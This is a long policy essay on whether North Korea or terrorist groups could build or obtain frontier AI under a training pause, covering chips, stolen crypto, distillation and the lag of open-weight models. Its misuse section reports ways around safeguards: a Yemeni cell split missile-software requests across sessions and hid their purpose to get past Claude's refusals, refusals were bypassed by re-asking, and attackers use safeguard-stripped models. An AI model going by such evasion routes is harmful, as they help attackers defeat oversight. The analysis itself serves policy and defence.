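Money now seems a much weaker limit on North Korea than it once did. In February 2025, hackers took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Globes' *כך הפכה קוריאה הצפונית לאיום הגדול ביותר של בורסות הקריפטו* reports that investigators can no longer trace about 90 per cent of it and that Bybit has recovered or frozen very little. Around 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor for both thefts, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

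North Korea denies the Binance theft, and President Trump said soon afterwards, "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI*. But private investigators who trace cryptocurrency agreed with the FBI that North Korea was responsible.

North Korea will not be able to spend all of it. By late November the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to The Korea Times' *US takes action to recover over $1.1 bil. in cryptocurrency* (2026). That leaves at most about $3.4 billion, before any further seizures. A researcher in The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* says the hackers hand the money to Chinese criminal groups for laundering. Those groups presumably keep a share. North Korea also has nuclear, missile and drone programmes to fund from what remains.

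Even so, $3.4 billion would buy the chips for the one-year run twice. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* compares North Korea's thefts of $7.4 billion in 2026 with a UN estimate of $16.45 billion for its whole economy in 2023.

Chips are therefore the main constraint. North Korea could probably pay for and power a slow run, and with time it could train the people. But it has not shown that it can obtain 10,000 or more modern chips. Smugglers might bring a few servers across the Yalu, but the two-year run would require about 1,750, with eight chips each. North Korea would have to keep them all working without a supplier of spare parts.

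### Help from Russia and China

North Korea has two potential patrons that could remove this obstacle. The documented help from China is mostly scientific. A 2016 UN resolution prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea, but about 70 of the 161 publications that 38 North counted had Chinese co-authors, some from universities that the United States has blacklisted for links to the Chinese army. 38 North found no sign that the joint work involved direct military applications. According to the South Korean institute's analysis, the chips in North Korean laboratories probably came through Chinese traders, but this does not show that the Chinese government approved.

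Russia has supplied North Korea with air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment, according to Kim, who cites a 2025 report by the group of governments that monitors the sanctions. Segye Ilbo also mentions North Korean AI researchers sent to Russia. But Russia imports its own high-performance processors, as a former South Korean diplomat pointed out in a report carried by The Moscow Times (2025), so it has few to give North Korea.

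Much of the rest is guesswork. North Korea showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* said it was plausible that Chinese companies had helped, but that nobody knew how the North had made it. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* says it more likely came from an existing open-weight model from China or the United States, and quotes 38 North on the country's lack of large data centres. None of these accounts describes a training cluster supplied by either patron.

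China could supply North Korea with restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped several routes by which these chips still reach China, and one importer under American scrutiny had brought in $4.6 billion worth. But Chinese companies want the chips for themselves, and China would supply North Korea with 14,000 of them only if its government chose to do so, or at least decided to overlook the transfer.

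Renting chips looks easier. Financial Express reports that the Chinese university that bought two H200s also had five contracts for computing time on Nvidia chips that other companies owned. A front company could sign the same kind of contract for North Korea, and 38 North warned in 2024 that cloud computing could defeat sanctions designed to stop physical goods. At $2 an hour, all the chip time used to train Grok 4 would cost less than a tenth of what the hackers took from Binance, and North Korea would need no chips or power at home.

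A front company can rent a few hundred chips without attracting much attention, but a customer who wants 14,000 for two years is one of the provider's largest, and the provider will want to know who it is. A careless or corrupt provider might not ask, but North Korea would still be relying on another country's government not to notice a cluster that large. If the cluster were in China, China would be the holdout that mattered.

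### What terrorist groups could afford

The 9/11 Commission found that the plotters of the September 2001 attacks spent between $400,000 and $500,000, and reported a CIA estimate that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year. Grok 4's final training run therefore cost about a thousand times as much as the attacks and about sixteen times al-Qaeda's annual spending.

If a group managed to rent chips at $2 an hour, $500,000 would buy 250,000 H100-hours, about a thousandth of what it took to train Grok 4. That is roughly the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. With today's methods, that compute would produce a better model than GPT-3, but the group could download a far stronger one for free.

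Unlike other terrorist groups, Islamic State had income on the scale needed to train a frontier model. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation in London estimated its income in 2014, when it governed millions of people in Syria and Iraq, at up to $1.9 billion. The upper figure would have covered the rental bill for Grok 4 more than three times. But Islamic State needed the money for fighters and administration, and it had no chip suppliers or experienced AI engineers. It was also under attack from the air, which would have put any data centre at risk. A group that again controlled territory and oil would warrant the most attention, though it would resemble a very weak state more than a terrorist cell and, like a state, would be visible.

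For ordinary groups, then, every input binds, and there is little point in asking which binds first.

### Manheim's answer, three years later

In 2023, after Manheim had argued for a multilateral moratorium, a reader asked how he would impose AI governance on Iran, North Korea and Russia, which might build their own chip factories. He replied that these were difficult problems but not immediate ones. None of the three produced chips or was particularly close to the frontier, so they were unlikely to speed up if manufacturers built monitoring into their chips and governments restricted cloud computing. A global moratorium would also give them less reason to try, since they would no longer need advanced AI to keep the balance of power. He did not think this would last forever, but thought the question could wait beyond "this decade, or maybe even next".

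His facts about North Korea have held up well. The country still has no advanced chip industry, its known research runs on hardware from 2016 to 2018, and its first public chatbot is most likely derived from another developer's model. Russia still depends on imported processors.

His conditions hold up less well. Blacklisted buyers can still get restricted chips in China, and they can also rent them. He also did not discuss what a holdout might do with several billion stolen dollars. He argued for export controls by noting that they had kept Iran and North Korea from nuclear weapons for decades. North Korea eventually got the bomb, but the example still fits his claim, which was about delay.

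### How long the barrier lasts

The weakest part of his answer is the timetable. Training gets cheaper as researchers find better methods and better data, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls every year. Published estimates of this gain range from about 3x to about 60x a year. If g is the yearly gain, a $500 million run becomes a $1 million run after ln(500)/ln(g) years. The middle column shows when the same run would cost $30 million, al-Qaeda's old annual budget:

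| Yearly gain | Years until $30 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| 6x | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 16x | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 60x | 0.7 | 1.5 |

This matters even more for chips than for money. A 500-fold gain would reduce the two-year run from 14,000 chips to 28, which would fit in four servers. A smuggler of the kind Daily NK describes could supply all 28, removing the obstacle that stops North Korea now.

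These estimates differ enough to change the conclusion. At 3x a year, the barrier around a model like Grok 4 lasts into the 2030s, and Manheim's "this decade" looks about right. At 60x, the barrier would be almost gone already. A model as good as Grok 4 should then cost about $2 million to train in late 2026, sixteen months after its release, compared with about $113 million at 3x. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. A follower can distil stronger models and copy methods that others have tested, so matching an old result can get cheaper much faster than reaching a new one. A holdout is a follower, so there is reason to take the higher figures seriously in its case. But a rate of 60x seems unlikely to last long, because two years of it would multiply efficiency by 3,600.

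The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, in late 2024, cost about $5.6 million and took 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable with leading closed models of the time. That cost excludes earlier research, and DeepSeek had an experienced team and other chips to practise on. Still, a determined state might manage to smuggle 2,048 chips, and V3 suggests that frontier training may not always require as many as the 200,000 used for Grok 4.

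A pause might slow these gains. Developers can confirm that some methods work only by testing them in large training runs, which a pause would forbid. Companies that could not sell better models would have less reason to pay for so many experiments, and followers would have no new frontier models to distil. If governments also limited the publication of training methods, as PauseAI suggests, holdouts would learn less from the work that continued.

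A pause could also speed up efficiency research. If it set its limit in FLOP, greater efficiency would be the only legal way to build a better model, and companies would have thousands of researchers and many chips free to work on it. A limit on ability, such as the one PauseAI proposes, would weaken that incentive because law-abiding companies couldn't build a forbidden model however efficient their methods were. Efficiency research could still make permitted models cheaper to train, which would also help holdouts. Chips would also keep improving unless the pause covered them.

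### Training spread over many small sites

A holdout might try to split training across several smaller sites instead of using one large data centre. The chips in a training run normally exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections, so companies put them in the same building. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. This cut communication about 500-fold, enough to make ordinary internet links usable.

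The American company Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, several thousand times less than Grok 4. Developers have since attempted larger runs, so this figure is not the method's upper limit.

Each site still has to hold a complete copy of the model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model alone take up about two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s or 250 RTX 2070s, and training needs several times more. So a site can be small, but a single gaming computer or hijacked laptop is too small to serve as one. Splitting training across sites therefore helps a terrorist cell very little.

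Splitting the work across sites also would not reduce the number of chips North Korea needs, and would increase it somewhat if training loses efficiency when the sites share updates less often. But it could hide the chips. A single site for the two-year run would draw 18 megawatts, while fourteen buildings with a thousand chips each would draw about 1.3 megawatts apiece, no more than a modest factory.

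## How fast AI capabilities reach those who cannot build them

A holdout that cannot train a frontier model can still use one, either by downloading one that someone else has published or by getting access to a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private and charges people to use it. So for North Korea or a terrorist group, how far ahead the leading developers are matters less than how quickly AI capabilities spread.

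### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In October 2025 it estimated the average lag at three months. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

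A general score can hide differences in the skills that worry governments most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked at hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

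Later figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, which has GLM-5.3 trailing by 6 to 7 months on a cyber index in October 2026. The main measurements are:

| Measurement | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, general index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, general index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber (AISI) | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
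| Open-weight behind closed, cyber (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's two rows suggest that the cyber gap narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap widened again.

The lags in the table all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The second measure matters more for a pause. The two can differ widely when the leader has just made a jump. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months before, while the best closed model of the day scored 60.

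In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag did not predict whether they would repeat those gains. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gives some reason to doubt that they will. According to The Decoder, the Chinese model Kimi K3 set a new record among open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software, and failed at the hardest levels. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2.

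Benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do in practice. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is in use. AISI's simulated networks also have no defenders fighting back. But AISI made no special effort to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined attacker might do better with them. Safeguards would hardly slow such an attacker down. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.6.

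### From published weights to a home computer

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer, and smaller ones lag further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

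That finding is more than a year old and covers general knowledge and reasoning rather than long attacks on networks, so it isn't enough to conclude that a laptop will run something like Mythos in 2027. But the trend is clear enough, and the cost of using AI is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been dropping by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

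A terrorist cell, then, must wait some months until somebody publishes a comparable model, and perhaps some more until a version fits on hardware the cell can hide. A state that can smuggle in a few servers only has to wait for the model to be published.

### The channels, and what a pause does to each

Published weights spread fastest because anyone can download them on the day of release. A pause would not recall them, and they can already do harm. In an October 2026 experiment on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000.

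A pause would stop developers from publishing models more capable than the best ones built before it, but they could still publish models that match those. Chinese companies could keep training until they caught up and then release the weights. If governments want to keep the last few months of progress before the pause from North Korea, they need to restrict publication as well as training.

Distillation takes more work, because a developer has to collect a very large number of answers from a stronger model. Toner (2026) described the most detailed report of this to a Senate committee in April. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, describes a larger campaign in September, in which Alibaba ran 151 million exchanges aimed at software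 engineering and long tasks. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, so companies cannot simply forbid it.

AI companies can make their models harder to distil. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic thinks this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts the effect will last. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. And when an AI writes software, the customer can see the code and the steps it took, which are useful training data even without the hidden reasoning.

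A pause would not end distillation, because existing models would stay on sale and followers could still train their own models on the outputs. But the models available to learn from would stop improving. To get well beyond their level, followers would need another method, such as training on programming problems where a computer can check the result.

A holdout that stole the leading model's weights would match the leader at once, and no company would be watching how it used them. North Korea's hackers have stolen billions of dollars from cryptocurrency exchanges, so they might be able to break into an AI company too. Copying a trillion-parameter model, at two terabytes, would take less than two days over a connection of 100 megabits a second, if the thieves could reach the file and nobody noticed the traffic. A pause would make theft more valuable because the stolen model would not go out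 of date, but it would also give companies time to improve their security while they had no newer model to protect. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours reports that some experts want limits to begin well before models become dangerous, partly because hackers can steal a model as soon as it exists.

Methods spread through papers, blog posts, staff who change jobs and conversations at parties. Developers who trail the leaders also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that leading companies pay a premium for new training data and practice tasks that suppliers sell for much less some months later. A pause would slow the spread of methods but not stop it, because researchers would keep what they knew and could still run small experiments.

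People who buy access under a false name can use the same models as other customers, with no lag. In China, resellers provide Anthropic's Claude through foreign intermediaries. But the developer can still refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts, so a group planning an attack may well prefer a weaker model that it runs itself. A pause would stop the models on sale from improving but would not otherwise change this kind of access.

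### Can the followers advance alone?

A follower that relies on any of these channels closes the gap and then stops, unless it can make progress by itself. Experts disagree about how much progress China could make by itself. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the policy researcher Kyle Chan treated distillation as a limited help to Chinese laboratories that also innovate, and attributed much of their disadvantage to a shortage of compute. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and that a cycle of copying explains this better than independent invention does.

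This second argument is weaker than it looks, because two developers whose compute grew at the same rate would also stay a constant distance apart, even if neither copied the other. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, is right that separating distillation from everything else would be complex.

### If the United States slowed down alone

ChinaTalk nevertheless tried to put a number on it in December 2026, in order to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. Its estimate has five steps:

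1. Chinese models are about seven months behind. This comes from Epoch AI, which found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
2. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. This figure and the next two come from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.
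3. Going by how ability has grown with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should be worth about 13 months.
4. Distillation gives China back about 6.5 of those months. The evidence for this is scarce and includes DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.
5. Thirteen months minus 6.5 leaves 6.5, which is close to the gap that Epoch AI observed.

ChinaTalk concludes from this that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. The government could limit companies' compute or their use of AI to automate research, or companies could keep building but wait longer to release new models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of new material to copy, and the gap might stay the same or grow.

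The first kind can be checked with the estimate's own numbers. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, then each halving of American compute costs a quarter of that, or 3.25 months. What remains depends on whether copying always recovers half of the lead or always recovers 6.5 months:

| Compute the US keeps | Lead from compute | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
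|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | none |

So the conclusion holds for a moderate limit. It is doubtful for a severe one.

The 16-fold figure is also open to question. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the United States has about five times China's compute and expects China to be three to six months behind. The estimates probably differ because the 16-fold figure compares the leading laboratories, while the five-fold figure compares whole countries, where chips are divided among many companies. The difference matters for a slowdown because the Chinese government could respond by concentrating the country's chips in one project. At the same rate of conversion from compute to time, a five-fold advantage gives a lead of only 7.5 months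 before accounting for any copying. If the United States limited itself to a quarter of its compute, that lead would shrink to about one month.

The estimate of the American lead may also be too low. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer because American companies often use their best models internally first. If the gap is nine months and copying recovered another 6.5, China on its own would be more than 15 months behind, rather than 13.

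None of this covers a full pause, in which American laboratories would stop training better models. Chinese laboratories could reach the level where the Americans stopped within months by copying them. Further progress would depend on their own compute, which this estimate puts 13 months behind what the Americans had. If that compute kept growing at its old rate, they would pass the American level after about 13 months, close to the 14 months that the catch-up formula gave for a near rival. Tighter export controls or the loss of American research to learn from could lengthen this period. Automated AI research could shorten it a great deal. 80,000 Hours describes a company whose thousands of automated researchers do several months' work during a rival's one-month pause.

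ChinaTalk's result therefore supports slowing AI development, or halting it for less than a year. It provides little support for the United States stopping alone for several years.

### Why North Korea is a different kind of follower

The calculation does not carry over to North Korea because it assumes a follower with a large and growing supply of compute, which North Korea has shown no sign of having. But the reasoning about what happens once the copying ends applies more strongly to North Korea than to China, because North Korea has no independent progress to fall back on.

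But North Korea can stay within months of the frontier without training its own models. It can download GLM-5.3 like anyone else, and a few smuggled servers would be enough to run it and adapt it for hacking. So although North Korea is many years behind in building AI, it is only about four to seven months behind in using it, the same lag as open-weight models.

This makes China's choices more important than America's. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. If the United States paused alone, those companies would catch up with the American frontier and perhaps pass it, and North Korea would get each new model the day they published it. If China joined the pause, North Korea's tools would stop improving at about the level of the paused models, apart from any improvements its own hackers could make. If China stopped publishing weights, North Korea would lose its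 easiest source of models whether or not anyone had paused, and would have to steal them or use them through false accounts.

The same holds for terrorist groups, though they would have to wait longer if they need a model that runs on a single gaming graphics card. An American pause alone would not determine what they can get in either case.

### The time that a lead gives defenders

The most serious argument against a pause on this ground is that the lag between leading developers and their followers protects people. When a closed model first becomes able to do something dangerous, banks, hospitals and software companies have some months to prepare before everyone can do it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". A pause would use up the buffer by letting the followers catch up.

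In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes controlling the most advanced AI at any given time from keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, away from criminals. For the first aim, a government can watch the few projects that need the most compute. The second gets harder every year as training gets cheaper. Toner compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with large enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land.

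She would use the delay to strengthen defences by training the operators of power grids and water systems, building new security software with the best models, checking orders of synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and detecting disease faster. She would also lengthen the delay by keeping the most capable models private for a time and predicting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, because limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends spending on resilience in cybersecurity and biosecurity while trying to extend the American lead.

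The reply is that a pause also stops new dangerous abilities from appearing, so there is less to prepare for. Suppose it takes six months for an ability to spread from the best closed model to a public one. Ability A appears just as a two-year pause begins, and ability B would have appeared three months later:

| | Without a pause | With a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| A appears | month 0 | month 0 |
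| A becomes public | month 6 | month 6 |
| B appears | month 3 | month 27 |
| B becomes public | month 9 | month 33 |

Defenders have six months to prepare for A with or without a pause, and possibly more under a pause if efficiency research slows. They also get six months' warning of B either way, but a pause delays B by two years. Defenders can use those two years to replace old software and build up stocks, though they won't know exactly what B will be.

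Defenders do lose their advantage in tools during a pause. Without one, a software company can always look for flaws with a model six months ahead of its attackers' model, but from the sixth month of a pause, both sides have equally good models. Toner thinks that using frontier models to defend against less advanced ones can work to some extent in some cases. A better model clearly helps find flaws, but it helps less when people cause the delay. In the Firefox experiment, the developers had already repaired the flaws, and the danger came from the time the repairs took to reach users.

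The table also assumes that nobody develops B during the pause. If a holdout did, the first sign might be an attack. China could develop B if an American pause lasted more than a year or so. North Korea seems very unlikely to do so for many years, unless training becomes far cheaper.

Toner argues against trying to contain dangerous models indefinitely, but she excludes measures aimed at the frontier. She also says that if several new threats arrived within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". That sounds to me like a reason to want the frontier to move more slowly. The buffer argument is strong against a pause that one country adopts and a capable rival ignores, but much weaker against a pause that covers everyone who could develop B.

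### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 the American government cut off everyone's access to two of the best AI models, more or less by accident. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). According to the Free Press Journal, the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers.

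The main facts are not in dispute. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so its wording is known only from Anthropic's description. According to MeriTalk, selected organisations got Mythos 5 back on 27 June, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was to be available worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) describes a two-week suspension, but the general suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days.

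This withdrawal of finished models left training alone, so it was nearly the reverse of a pause. But it shows that a government can shut down a closed model within hours, which nobody can do to an open-weight one. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released the same month, remained available to download throughout.

It also cut off defenders along with everyone else. That same month, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

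*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, uses the episode as evidence against pausing. It notes that, according to Anthropic, users could reproduce in rival systems the weakness that had worried the government. This is a fair objection to restricting one company, though Anthropic had an interest in making it, but it has little bearing on a limit that applies to every company. Anthropic said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

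Nineteen days is too short to show whether anyone caught up, because the lag is four months or more. The most useful lesson about North Korea is that a company unable to tell quickly which of its customers are foreign will also have trouble spotting a North Korean who signs up under someone else's name.

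## What reported attacks and controlled trials show AI adds

North Korean hackers and some armed groups already use AI, although none of them is known to have trained a frontier model. Their use of AI is not enough to establish the third premise. A pause is to blame for a holdout's attack only if AI made the attack possible or worse, and if newer models used by others would have prevented it. Reports of real attacks seldom show even whether AI made the attack possible or worse, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have managed without it. Controlled trials can better measure what AI adds, but only for the people and models they test.

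### North Korean workers and hackers

North Korea earns foreign currency from IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of them used its model Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews and do the work. About 80 per cent of the use Anthropic saw was consistent with someone holding a job. The workers asked Claude to fix routine code, explain how to use Outlook and interpret a colleague's smiley face.

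Anthropic concluded that these workers could not program or write professional English without a model. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send out, and Anthropic thinks AI has removed that limit. If so, AI has changed who can carry out the fraud. But Anthropic based this conclusion on the questions the workers asked, and many competent programmers also ask models to debug routine code. The FBI estimates that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and nobody has worked out how much of that depends on AI.

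The same report also describes a campaign that succeeded without Claude. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four Claude accounts while running Contagious Interview, a campaign in which fake recruiters infect programmers' computers. Anthropic's automatic checks banned two of the accounts at once, and the group abandoned the others without entering a prompt. The campaign still went on to compromise more than 140 victims. The hackers may have used another company's model, which Anthropic could not have seen, or they may not have needed one.

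The security company Expel could see more of another group's work because the hackers left their prompts exposed. According to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026), the group used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI programming tool, to write malicious software that reached 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 developers' computers. The wallets held up to $12 million in the first quarter of 2026, though Expel could not confirm how much the hackers withdrew. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, said that few of the IT workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled, and that AI lets the less skilled ones run successful campaigns.

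This is probably the best evidence that AI has given North Korea something it lacked. The sum is only about 0.8 per cent of the $1.5 billion Bybit theft.

### From chatbots to attack software

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) described AI as a "force multiplier" for the North Korean IT workers, with people still choosing the targets and deciding what to deploy. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft had not yet seen attackers make large-scale use of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves.

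By 29 October Microsoft was tracking eight North Korean groups that used AI. Infobae reports that three had built it into all their work, four were quickly expanding their use and one made more limited use of it. One group posed as recruiters from three fake companies within five days in June. Another produced more than 100 decoy documents in August and September, sometimes dozens within a few minutes. Microsoft said people still directed the operations.

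Speed is easier to observe than its effect on victims. According to OKDIARIO's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*, one group may have generated synthetic voices and video, but Microsoft could not measure their effect.

Two of the eight groups had also started using ARTEX, a program that tests a network's security by attacking it. A person sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership in November and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

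ARTEX is a framework that connects to almost any language model, including open-weight ones with their safeguards removed, as Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) explains. So a group's use of ARTEX does not reveal whose model it relies on, and no single company can watch the activity or cut it off. The original author withdrew the code in October, but others had already copied it. By late November researchers had counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

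The fastest reported attacks came from other attackers. A group aligned with the Chinese state went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. Help Net Security reports that in another case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to copying a victim's data in five minutes. Microsoft found no new techniques in any of this activity. ARTEX also does nothing to conceal its activity, and its bursts of rapid requests stand out in network logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and warned that later ones may be harder to detect.

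ARTEX is ordinary software, so a ban on training more capable models would not stop anyone from writing a better version. Attackers could keep improving while the models stayed the same, though defenders could also write better software around those models. North Korean groups were using ARTEX within about four months of its release, without building anything themselves.

Some North Korean hackers may already be using AI where the AI companies can't monitor them. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that the hacking group Kimsuky had installed AI models on its own machines. The claim rests on Genians' evidence alone, as cyberwarrior76 points out in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, and nobody has verified it independently. If the claim is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's records will show less and less of what North Korea does with AI. The records so far may also be skewed toward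 North Korea's IT workers. A Microsoft analyst on The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2026) said that these workers operate in loose cells and can try new tools freely, while the country's intelligence-focused hacking groups are more bureaucratic.

### North Korea's drones and missiles

North Korea also advertises AI in its weapons. State media reported in September 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones and ordered faster work on AI for them. In February 2026 they presented a 600-millimetre rocket launcher and said its guidance used AI. Outside experts have not been able to inspect these weapons, and a government that wants to look modern has reason to use the term "AI" loosely.

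Even if the claims are true, they have little to do with frontier models. A drone that recognises a tank through its camera needs a small, specialised model that fits on an onboard chip. North Korean researchers could train one on the kind of graphics cards they are known to have. A pause on frontier training would not affect this work, and continued American progress on large language models would do little to stop such drones.

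Language models can help with weapons in another way, by writing the software. The best-documented example comes from Yemen.

### Armed groups and lone attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and two kinds of missile, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic did not name the cell's affiliation.

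The cell ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them separate jobs. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell got others through by hiding their purpose and splitting the work across sessions. It then test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

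In this case the model was a closed American one, and it clearly saved labour. It did not supply the rocket, the launch site or the expertise the cell already had. On the available evidence it did not change the outcome, though it might have with a few more months.

Groups such as Islamic State seem to use AI mostly for propaganda. UN monitors and Europol, the European Union's police agency, both emphasised this use in 2025. In 2024, Islamic State supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Translation and fake presenters make propaganda cheaper to produce, but nobody has shown how many recruits they bring in. They also don't require a frontier model, since free image and voice generators are good enough. There is much less evidence that organised groups use AI to plan attacks.

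The evidence on lone attackers is clearer, because police can read their messages afterwards. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, but guards arrested him before he hurt anyone. His trial heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot, which had encouraged him. The chatbot did not make him more skilled at carrying out an attack.

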